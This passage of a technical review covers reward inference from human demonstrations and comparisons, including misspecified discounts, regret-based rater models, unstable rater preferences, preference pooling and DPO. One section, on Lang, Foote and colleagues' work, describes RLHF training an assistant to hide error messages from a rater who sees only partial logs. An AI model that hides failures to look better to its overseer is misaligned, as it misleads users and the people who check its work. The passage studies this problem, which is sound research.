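The pattern does affect the rest of the ranking. Suppose three roads are worth −13, −14 and −16 to a driver, and she takes them on 60%, 10% and 30% of mornings, the third out of habit. A Boltzmann observer infers that the first road is best, but ranks the third above the second. If the first road closes, a system using this reward will choose the worse of the two remaining roads.

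Even the weaker standard fails if the most common action isn't the best one. This can happen when the person follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. Under that model, 55% of drivers took the road that forks, even though it was slower. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model would conclude that the slower road was better.

### A wrong discount

The second column of the table assumes that the observer knows the person's discount and how the environment works. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three models is robust to an error in either, even by the weaker standard. The only exception for the discount is an environment in which actions don't affect what happens next. The result covers any model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping (for the discount) or S′-redistribution (for the environment), so it would also apply to many models that are more realistic.

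Take the player from the small game, who chooses 10 one step later over 8 now 73% of the time because, with γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 9 to her. An observer who wrongly assumes that γ is 0.5 needs a later reward x that gives the same gap:

0.5x − 8 = 1, so x = 18.

This reward predicts her choices perfectly, so more observations of the same choice won't reveal the mistake. Later, a system plans for her with the correct discount of 0.9 and values the delayed outcome at 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. It therefore turns down a sure 12 for an outcome that is worth 9 to her.

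If the system kept the wrong discount, the two errors would cancel in this choice, because 0.5 × 18 is also 9. They would not cancel with a different delay. An outcome of 10 that comes two steps later is worth 8.1 to her, but the system would value it at 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 and take a sure 5 instead.

The same arithmetic applies to a wrong belief about probability. If the reward of 10 comes immediately but only with probability 0.9, an observer who thinks the probability is 0.5 will again infer a reward of 18.

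Such errors are likely in practice. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and Skalse and Abate note that engineers often choose the discount factor γ somewhat arbitrarily.

### When a small error stays small

Assuming a discount of 0.5 is a large error when the true discount is 0.9. If the observer assumes 0.89, the inferred reward is 10.11 rather than the 18 inferred with 0.5, and a system that plans with 0.9 values the delayed outcome at 9.1, close to the correct value of 9. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount would lead to similar policies, but left the question for later work.

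Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had already given conditions under which small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, and measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one. Their main result is

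average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

If we halve the divergence, the bound on the squared error halves too, and the bound on the error itself falls by about 30%.

The result assumes that a single θ fits the data best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action curves downwards by at least an amount c as θ changes. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that this natural-sounding condition fails in a grid of nine squares, where going up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6.

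They also proved that inference can fail badly without such assumptions. When actions are continuous, for any dataset there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, but whose reward the observer gets wrong by a large part of the possible range. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers but is oddly attracted to a tiny interval around 1. If the only observed choice is 1, the observer concludes that she likes high numbers. The interval can be so narrow that it hardly changes her overall behaviour, but the example works only because the data fall inside it, which Hong and colleagues thought unlikely in practice.

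The experiments support this view. In three grid worlds, the simulated person was either short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning. In each case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Ten people also played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then inferred where the players were trying to land, using models of the players that ranged from a near-optimal one to the imitation program itself. The closer the model was to the imitation program, the smaller the error in the inferred landing place.

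This result is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The observer had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Each better model was also a mixture containing more of the right answer, whereas a researcher who corrects one mistake may leave others in place. In Milli and Dragan's example about routes, a more accurate model led to worse inferences for this reason. Hong and colleagues conclude that improving the model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but they prove only that the upper limit on the error falls, and the error itself can still rise while staying below that limit.

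The limit can also be too high to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence caused by a wrong discount is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in γ) / ((1 − assumed γ)(1 − true γ)).

Suppose the observer assumes a discount of 0.98 when the true discount is 0.97, in a grid like the paper's, with five actions and rewards of up to 4. The formula then limits the divergence to about 667. But θ lay between 1 and 4 in the paper's tests, so the squared error could never exceed 9. The theorem gives a tighter limit than that only if c is above about 148. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula that small errors in the discount do little harm.

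### When a small error becomes large

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They objected to measuring error by the distance between two lists of reward values. Doubling every reward changes the values a lot but doesn't change how policies rank. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but lead to opposite behaviour.

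Their own measure first removes the parts of each reward that don't affect the ordering of policies, then scales what remains to the same length and takes half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two rewards put all policies in the same order and 1 if they put them in opposite orders. A reward of zero everywhere is 0.5 from any reward that distinguishes between policies, so an error of 0.5 is about as bad as having learned nothing.

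By this measure, any error in the discount or in the model of how the environment works, however small, can produce an error of at least 0.5 in the reward, while a wrong β still produces no error.

Potential shaping can turn a tiny error in the discount into a large error in value. Instead of a single reward of 10.11 at the end, the observer who assumes γ = 0.89 could infer a penalty of 890 on the first step and a reward of 1,010.11 on the second. Together these are still worth 9 at γ = 0.89, so they explain the person's choices equally well. But at γ = 0.9 they are worth 19.1, and a system that uses them would turn down a sure 19 for something worth 9. As with the extreme rewards for the ferry, an algorithm biased toward moderate numbers probably wouldn't choose these.

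Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed behaviour itself, such as those from limited data. They proved that, under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can almost reverse the inferred ordering. With β = 1, for example, a driver who prefers the main road by 0.001 takes it on 50.025% of mornings, and one who prefers the back road by 0.001 takes the main road on 49.975%. The two drivers have opposite preferences, but we would need about four million mornings to tell them apart reliably.

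If β really is 1, the driver loses only 0.001 in reward by choosing the wrong road, so this mistake hardly matters. But the same percentages fit a very erratic driver with a β of 0.001 and a gap in reward of 1, who loses a thousand times as much. Skalse and Abate use a measure that ignores the size of the rewards, so it treats both mistakes as equally serious.

### Which case is typical

The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other. If we average Hong and colleagues' second assumption over the person's actions, we get

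divergence between the policies for θ and θ′ ≥ (c/2) × (distance between θ and θ′)².

This condition requires rewards that are far apart to lead to clearly different behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that a model can withstand small changes in behaviour exactly when it meets a condition of this kind. They also showed that the standard models don't meet it if every reward function is possible. For example, two rewards that differ only by potential shaping lead to the same behaviour however far apart they are, so no positive c satisfies the condition.

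Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits best, which is usually false, and for leaving open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Both criticisms are fair for a reward function that can take any form. They are weaker when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, because different positions lead to different behaviour. Hong and colleagues acknowledged that they had set aside the problem of identifiability and that better measures of error exist.

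The harm a small error does therefore depends partly on how many kinds of reward the observer considers. Restricting them can remove extreme ones, such as the penalty of 890, but the true reward must still be among those that remain. The restriction can also make the problem trivial. Skalse and Abate note that if only one step in the environment can carry a reward, the discount doesn't affect which policy is best, so a wrong discount doesn't prevent the observer from finding that policy.

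Skalse and Abate accept that their analysis covers the worst case, in which a single pair of rewards is enough to make a model fail. They suggest asking instead how likely a large error is. If people's true rewards are usually simple and the algorithm prefers simple rewards, a model only has to be robust for simple rewards. Nobody has shown that human preferences are simple, and whether they are may depend on the kind of choice, such as a route or a career.

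A short list of possible rewards isn't enough to infer the reward accurately if the model of the person is badly wrong. Chan and colleagues' observer had only 64 rewards to choose from, and still did very badly when it mistook short-sightedness for noise. Hong and colleagues' results concern models that are close to the truth.

An experiment could test which case is more common. Researchers could give people a known reward to pursue, as Ghosal and colleagues did with coloured tiles, in tasks that involve delays and chance. They could then infer the reward using slightly wrong discounts, first allowing only a few possible rewards and then many more, and measure how much of the true reward a system gets when it plans with the inferred reward and the correct discount. If the system still gets nearly all of it when the observer considers thousands of parameters, small errors in the model are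 probably manageable. If it gets much less, the extreme rewards in Skalse and Abate's proofs are a practical problem too.

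## From 2022: what raters are assumed to know, and how they choose

Some mistakes that spoil demonstrations can't affect ratings. A driver who has never heard of a shortcut won't take it, but she can still say which of two finished trips went better. But learning from raters requires other things of people, as the table shows.

| | A demonstrator, in IRL | A rater, in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | Knows what each action is likely to lead to | Needs none, if she only adds up the rewards she sees |
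| Planning | Weighs consequences as far ahead as her discount reaches | None |
| Skill | Can do the task at least roughly | Can recognise the better result |
| Options | Everything she could have done | The two outputs on her screen |
| View of what happened | Knows the situation she is acting in | Sees everything that matters in both outputs |
| Stability | Wants the same things throughout | Wants the same things in every comparison, and the same things as the other raters |

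The assumption in the table's row on options is hard to meet in IRL because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, calculating the likelihood of a demonstration requires a complete list of the available choices. The assumptions in the rater's column look easier to meet. From 2022, researchers tested several of them, beginning with the assumption that a rater doesn't plan.

### Judging by regret

Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes that a rater adds up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubted this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Suppose a walker receives a reward of −1 for each step until she reaches her goal. One clip shows her taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that raters will choose each half the time, but most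 people would surely choose the first.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. With β = 1, the two models are

summed reward: P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)))

regret: P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1))),

where the regret of a clip is Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] over its steps. Each term is the advantage of the action under the optimal policy, with its sign reversed. If nothing is left to chance and there is no discounting, the sum simplifies to

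V\*(first state) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(last state)).

The walker's steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. Each step away has a regret of 2, because she wastes that step and needs another to undo it. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, and the model predicts that raters will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify the optimal policies. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the clip is optimal. So if raters compare every pair of clips of a given length, the top-ranked clips contain only optimal actions, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. Two reward functions that lead to the same choices have the same top-ranked clips, and therefore the same optimal policies. The proof holds for any form of noise, as long as the clip with less regret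 wins more than half the time and clips with equal regret each win half the time.

Summed reward gives no such guarantee when raters make no mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the choice is between a sure 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A perfect rater who judges by summed reward ranks winning first, the sure 0 second and losing last in both cases. A rater who judges by regret ranks both results of the gamble above the sure 0 if the prize is 11, and below it if the prize is 9.

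### The rater as a demonstrator

To judge regret, a rater has to know what the best behaviour would have been, so she needs the knowledge and planning that the table requires only of demonstrators. If she compares two single actions, a and a′, from the same state, V\* cancels:

regret of a′ − regret of a = Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, a′).

She therefore chooses between the actions by the Boltzmann rule on Q\*, as Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrator would with only two options. In the game where going left gives a reward of 0 and then 10, while going right gives 8 at once, a rater who judges by regret prefers the first step left to going right 73% of the time. A rater who adds up the rewards she sees compares 0 with 8 and almost never prefers the step left.

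This resemblance also brings back some of the ambiguity of demonstrations. Comparing finished ferry trips could reveal whether the traveller values landing at X more than landing at Y. Under the regret model it can't, because both trips result from the same decision to take the ferry, so the rater is indifferent between them whatever the two places are worth. Potential shaping doesn't change regret either, so Skalse and Abate's results about a wrong discount apply to such a rater too. The regret model also makes the computation harder, because an algorithm has to estimate V\* and Q\* for every reward it considers, much as in early IRL. Knox and colleagues used an approximation to avoid solving the planning problem again each time.

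To find out how people really judge, the researchers taught paid online workers to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. The workers then compared short clips of the game. After the researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

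| Model | Average loss on unseen comparisons | Roughly the probability given to a person's actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model, though neither predicted them well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. When the researchers learned rewards from sets of 18 to about 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had included some of those comparisons only to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

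The game was designed to make good routes hard to work out, so this was a fairly demanding test of the regret model. But everybody had practised driving the van beforehand, whereas a contractor comparing legal advice may have much less idea of what the best answer would have been.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that if people judge by regret, engineers who assume they judge by summed reward have been learning the optimal advantage function. This happens because both models add up a number for each step, and under the regret model that number is the advantage.

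Using the exact advantage as a reward does little harm. At any discount, the highest advantage in every state is 0, so the best possible return is also 0, and an agent achieves it only by taking an optimal action at every step. Potential shaping with Φ = V\* turns the true reward into the advantage. This makes the task easier to learn, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

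But training finds the advantage only approximately, and comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine a constant added to every step. Suppose a cleaning robot can drive round the room again or return to its dock, and returning is best. The true advantages are 0 for returning and −1 for another lap. If the learned values are 2 and 1 instead, and the robot treats them as rewards without discounting, it earns 1 for every lap and never docks. If they are −2 and −3, it docks at once, but the same kind of error would make a robot meant to patrol all night stop early.

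Knox and colleagues predicted that this depends on loops, which are sequences of actions that return to the state where they began. If some loop has a positive total reward, the agent never finishes, and if every loop has a negative total, it always does. They compared treating the learned values as rewards with taking the highest-valued action in each state, a choice that doesn't change when the same constant is added to every value. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the researchers correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Extending clips past the end of the task with zero-reward steps reduced the error in the constant but didn't remove it.

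This gives another interpretation of how companies train chatbots. The usual method scores each answer and ignores the rest of the conversation, as if the discount were 0. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but reasonable if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the answer's effect on what comes later. The training code is the same under both interpretations. For the advantage interpretation to hold, raters have to foresee where each answer would take the conversation, and the study with the delivery van can't show that they do.

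### Training people to fit the model

Engineers can also try to change how people judge. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to consider only what they saw in each clip, but didn't test whether the instruction worked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used the delivery game to test several ways of steering people towards either model, each against a control group.

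| What participants received | People per group | Steering towards summed reward | Steering towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summed reward or regret of each clip, on screen | 39 to 43 | Worked | Worked |
| Training in how to calculate it | 10 | Worked | Worked |
| The same training, followed by a new game | 10 | Worked | No effect |
| A differently worded question | 9 | Small effect | No significant effect |

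Showing people the right figure isn't possible in practice, because raters are only needed when the reward is unknown. Rewording the question is easy, and asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" made people slightly more likely to choose by summed reward.

Better agreement with the model didn't always lead to a better learned reward. People trained to use summed reward followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what summed-reward comparisons can identify. In the new game, the regret model fitted untrained people's answers better than the summed-reward model fitted trained people's answers. The groups were small, but these results suggest that choosing a model that already fits how people answer may be easier than training them to follow a different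 one.

The two ways of judging can also complement each other. A rater judging by results can say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while a rater judging by decisions can say that buying the ticket was a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Both models assume that the rater sees what the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when she doesn't. They assume that she forms a belief about what probably happened from what she can see, then chooses by applying the Boltzmann rule to the average returns under that belief.

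In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add a short instruction to its command to discard error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, either the assistant didn't try to install it, or it tried, failed and hid the error.

For example, suppose an attempt succeeds half the time and success is worth 6 to the user. A failure with an error message is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix, and not trying 0. The rater thinks half of all silent logs conceal a failure, so she values a silent log at −3.

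| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |
| Tries and shows any error | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5 |

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater sees everything, so it learns the values in the last column and trains the assistant to hide errors. This rater is already quite suspicious, but with these numbers, hiding errors earns a higher reward unless she thinks that more than five in six logs that show no error come from failed runs.

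Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly optimal policy, it makes the rater overestimate the return by more on average and also looks better to her. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem. Suppose another program prints nothing when it installs successfully, but the assistant can make it print a long report. A silent success is worth 6, and a success with a report is worth 5 because the user dislikes reading it. If the rater thinks that only half of silent logs come from successes and that in the rest the assistant didn't try, which is worth 0, she values a silent success at 3. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to print reports that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the rater underestimates the learned policy less than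 she would the optimal one, but the learned policy's real return is lower. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that whenever the rater's view is a fixed function of what happened, and RLHF prefers a policy that isn't really optimal to one that is, the preferred policy must show at least one of the two faults. The reason is simple. Averaged over a policy's behaviour,

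apparent value = real value + overestimation − underestimation.

If the apparent value goes up while the real value goes down, then either overestimation has increased or underestimation has decreased.

### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

An engineer who knew exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log could allow for those beliefs, but the rater's comparisons might still leave the return undetermined. They cannot reveal a change to the returns that averages to zero under her beliefs whatever she sees. The engineer only has to consider changes that a reward function could produce by giving a number to each state. Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the return, up to a constant, exactly when no nonzero change meets both conditions.

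In the example with the long report, the ambiguity vanishes. Rewards for individual states can't produce the only change in returns that the rater couldn't notice, because the same states also contribute to the returns of other sequences, and her choices determine those returns.

In the example with the hidden error, some ambiguity remains even when the machine's model of the rater is correct, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. If the rater thinks both equally likely, her choices show only that the two kinds of success are worth 6 on average. Values of 106 for success with errors hidden and −94 for success with errors shown would fit her choices perfectly, and a machine that learned those values would always hide errors.

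With the real values in the table, the user loses only 0.5 per attempt from that mistake, but in general the loss has no limit. Suppose two outcomes look the same to a rater who thinks them equally likely, and their real values are 1,000 and −1,000. She treats both as worth the average, 0. A machine that has the two values swapped fits her choices as well as one that has them right, and it will bring about the worse outcome if it can. The same is true if we replace 1,000 with any larger number.

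Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four simulated cases. Standard RLHF didn't find the best action in any of them, while modelling the rater's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the theory still predicted some ambiguity, so they attributed the success to luck. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned return. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results for demonstrations, but someone would still have to find out what each rater believes about thousands of lines of log. Paying for a full inspection of some outputs, which Lang and colleagues mention as an alternative, may be more practical.

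### Whether raters have stable preferences

Raters may not have a settled view even of what they can see. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a method from psychology known as choice blindness. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. On four trials, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

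The participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One had chosen an answer saying that Lucifer's link with the morning star comes from the planet Venus. She then praised the other answer for its accuracy, although it called Lucifer himself a planet.

The experiment is better evidence against trusting raters' explanations than against trusting their choices, which may not have been arbitrary. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation fitted the answer the person had chosen, as if they remembered it and hadn't noticed the change. Another 21% fitted the substituted answer, and 35.5% were too vague to tell. The page showed only one answer at a time, so participants couldn't check it against the other. A company using RLHF records the original click, which the swap didn't alter.

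A more direct test is to ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions for a second time after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

The Bradley–Terry model can account for this. A rater who picks the better answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will agree with herself on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. By the same calculation, these people picked the better answer about 85% of the time when their preference was strong and 71% when it was slight. The Boltzmann rule predicts this pattern of fewer mistakes on larger gaps. The sample is tiny, though, and a repeat test can't detect a bias that affects both of a rater's choices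 in the same way.

To test how wrong labels affect reward models, Wu trained two small models on a public set of about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other. But the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%. We should expect this from random reversals. If 73% of raters prefer an answer and we reverse 30% of their labels, 59% of the labels still favour it. The inferred score gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.37, but the order stays the same. An engineer who checks only accuracy would therefore miss most of the damage.

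Errors did much more harm when they were concentrated on close calls. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. The errors were artificial, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real labels are wrong.

### Lowering β when a bias is likely

Systematic errors are harder to deal with than random ones, because adding more raters doesn't average them out. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, who studied philosophy and was deeply concerned about discrimination and social justice. Most said she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

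Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving each comparison its own β. A language model reads the question and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The suspicious choice then has very little influence on the learned reward. Because D depends on the choice and not just on the question, a rater who gets the Linda question right keeps her full influence.

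Horter and colleagues tested this on a large set of questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times out of four. A language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training on these labels, about 1.7% after training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β.

The method depends heavily on some raters choosing correctly. Lowering β weakens a biased choice but never counts it as evidence for the other answer, so if three raters in four are biased, the correct answer wins only when the unbiased raters' β is more than three times that of the biased ones. The method also depends heavily on the language model that looks for bias. For the 21 biases the model identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points, but for the four where the model's accuracy was below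 55%, the improvement was at most one point. In effect, engineers are using a language model to supply the kind of normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong said was necessary. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to decide that people don't want what they chose. That risk seems small for questions of logic and much larger for questions of taste.

### Pooling people who disagree

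A reward model usually learns from many raters, and a group can be inconsistent even if each member is consistent. If three raters rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, described in the eighteenth century. No single reward function fits all three majority preferences.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that what a reward model learns from such a group depends on which pairs the raters saw. The best fit is a three-way tie only if all three pairs are equally common. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the two odds of 2 to 1 multiply to 4 to 1, and the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do.

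A group can have a clear favourite even when no reward function fits all its preferences. If everyone in the example likes a fourth answer best, that answer beats each of the other three, which still form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no answer beats all the others, there must be a cycle, so no reward function fits the group's preferences.

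Pooling can go wrong without any cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but that the learning algorithm doesn't receive, such as who is answering. As *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates their theorem, standard RLHF then ranks answers by the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it wins across all pairs. *Jackpot!* gives an example in which two people rank colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but the Borda count puts red first, with seven wins to blue's six and green's two.

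If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, red gets a reward 0.31 higher than blue. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. Green affects the result because all five people prefer red to green, which raises red's reward. If the company had asked only about red and blue, blue would have got the higher reward.

A learned reward can contradict even a unanimous preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of features. For some groups of voters, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks one option above another that every voter prefers. The two options differ only slightly, and the weights that best fit all the other pairs put them in the wrong order. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), later work showed that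 reweighting the comparisons can prevent this.

Another response is to do without a reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method for finding a policy that no other policy can beat in more than half of comparisons. For the colours, it chooses blue. For the cycle, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time. This is fair in a sense, but whichever answer the group gets, two-thirds of them would prefer another.

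### Which of these errors affect demonstrations

None of the experiments in this section tested whether demonstrators make the same errors, but some should carry over. Someone who picks the wrong answer to the Linda question as a rater would probably also write it as a demonstrator. Horter and colleagues suggest that varying β could help with demonstrations too.

Partial observation affects the two methods differently. A demonstrator who doesn't see that an installation has failed will teach a machine to repeat the failure, and an observer who assumes she knew may conclude that she wanted it. But her blind spots affect only what she does. RLHF rewards the machine for looking good to the rater, which gives it an incentive to find whatever the rater overlooks.

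Pooling affects both kinds of data, and it can push them in opposite directions. If the five people each write down their favourite colour instead of comparing pairs, three write blue and two write red. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, blue's reward is then 0.41 higher than red's, while the comparisons put red 0.31 higher than blue. Demonstrations also show only first choices, so an answer that everyone ranks second would never appear. An engineer who saw only the two sets of data might think that people's preferences change between writing and judging, although all five people were consistent throughout.

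## From 2023: both methods in language models

The standard pipeline for chatbots trains the model to imitate written demonstrations and fits a reward function only to comparisons. From 2023, researchers also trained models on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function, and fitted reward functions to demonstrations. Both methods are based on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

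### Reading a reward off a policy

For a prompt x, the best policy under the KL penalty is, as before,

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / N(x),

where N(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ log N(x).

The reward minus the penalty is therefore λ log N(x) for every answer, so this is also the best policy's average score.

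The equation for r reverses RLHF. We start from a policy, assume it is the best one under the penalty, and work out the reward that would make it so. This is an IRL step, with the policy as the demonstrator. Like Cao and colleagues' formula for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, it leaves one number undetermined for each state, which here is a prompt.

Suppose the responses X, Y and Z again have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy produces them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and λ is 1.

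| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy | log(best/reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.97 |
| Y | 1 | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.03 |
| Z | 0 | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.03 |

Each value in the last column is 1.03 below the true reward, because log N(x) is 1.03. The gaps between the responses are correct.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train a language model on comparisons in a single step. Nobody can compute N(x) for a real chatbot, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so λ log N(x) cancels:

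P(A over B) = σ(λ log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − λ log(π(B)/π_ref(B))),

where σ is the logistic function and π is the model in training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts π to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss is the usual one for a reward model, with λ log(π/π_ref) in place of r.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the current model ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has a counterpart of the form λ log(π/π_ref) that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. This difference affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy, so in principle the method loses no generality by using only rewards of this form.

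They tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, against proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm usually used for the reinforcement learning stage. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. In a task of writing positive film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

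### Solutions that RLHF rules out

DPO has solutions that RLHF lacks, as Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed with three responses. The reference policy produces A and B half the time each and never produces C. The data contain one comparison, in which a rater preferred A to B. If the trained model produces A with probability a and B with probability b, the DPO loss is

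log(1 + (b/a)^λ).

This reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero, whatever a is. A model that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimises it, even though no rater has seen C. RLHF can't produce this model, because π\* multiplies the reference probability of C, which is zero, by an exponential. Xu and colleagues proved that every solution of RLHF also minimises the DPO loss, so DPO can also make the errors that RLHF makes by exploiting its reward model.

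The example depends on C having zero probability under the reference policy. A real language model gives almost every text some probability, so RLHF can reach the same policy if its reward model happens to score C high enough. Suppose the reference policy produces C one time in a thousand and splits the rest evenly. With λ at 0.1, a reward for C that is 0.84 above the reward for A is enough to make the best policy produce C nine times as often as A. The raters' comparisons don't include C, so they can't rule out such a reward.

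The more practical difference is that RLHF generates new answers during training and applies the KL penalty to them, while DPO only adjusts the probabilities of answers in its dataset. When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer, that probability can move to any other answer, including one outside the dataset. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts and eight responses, with comparisons for only some pairs. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response outside the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from producing them often.

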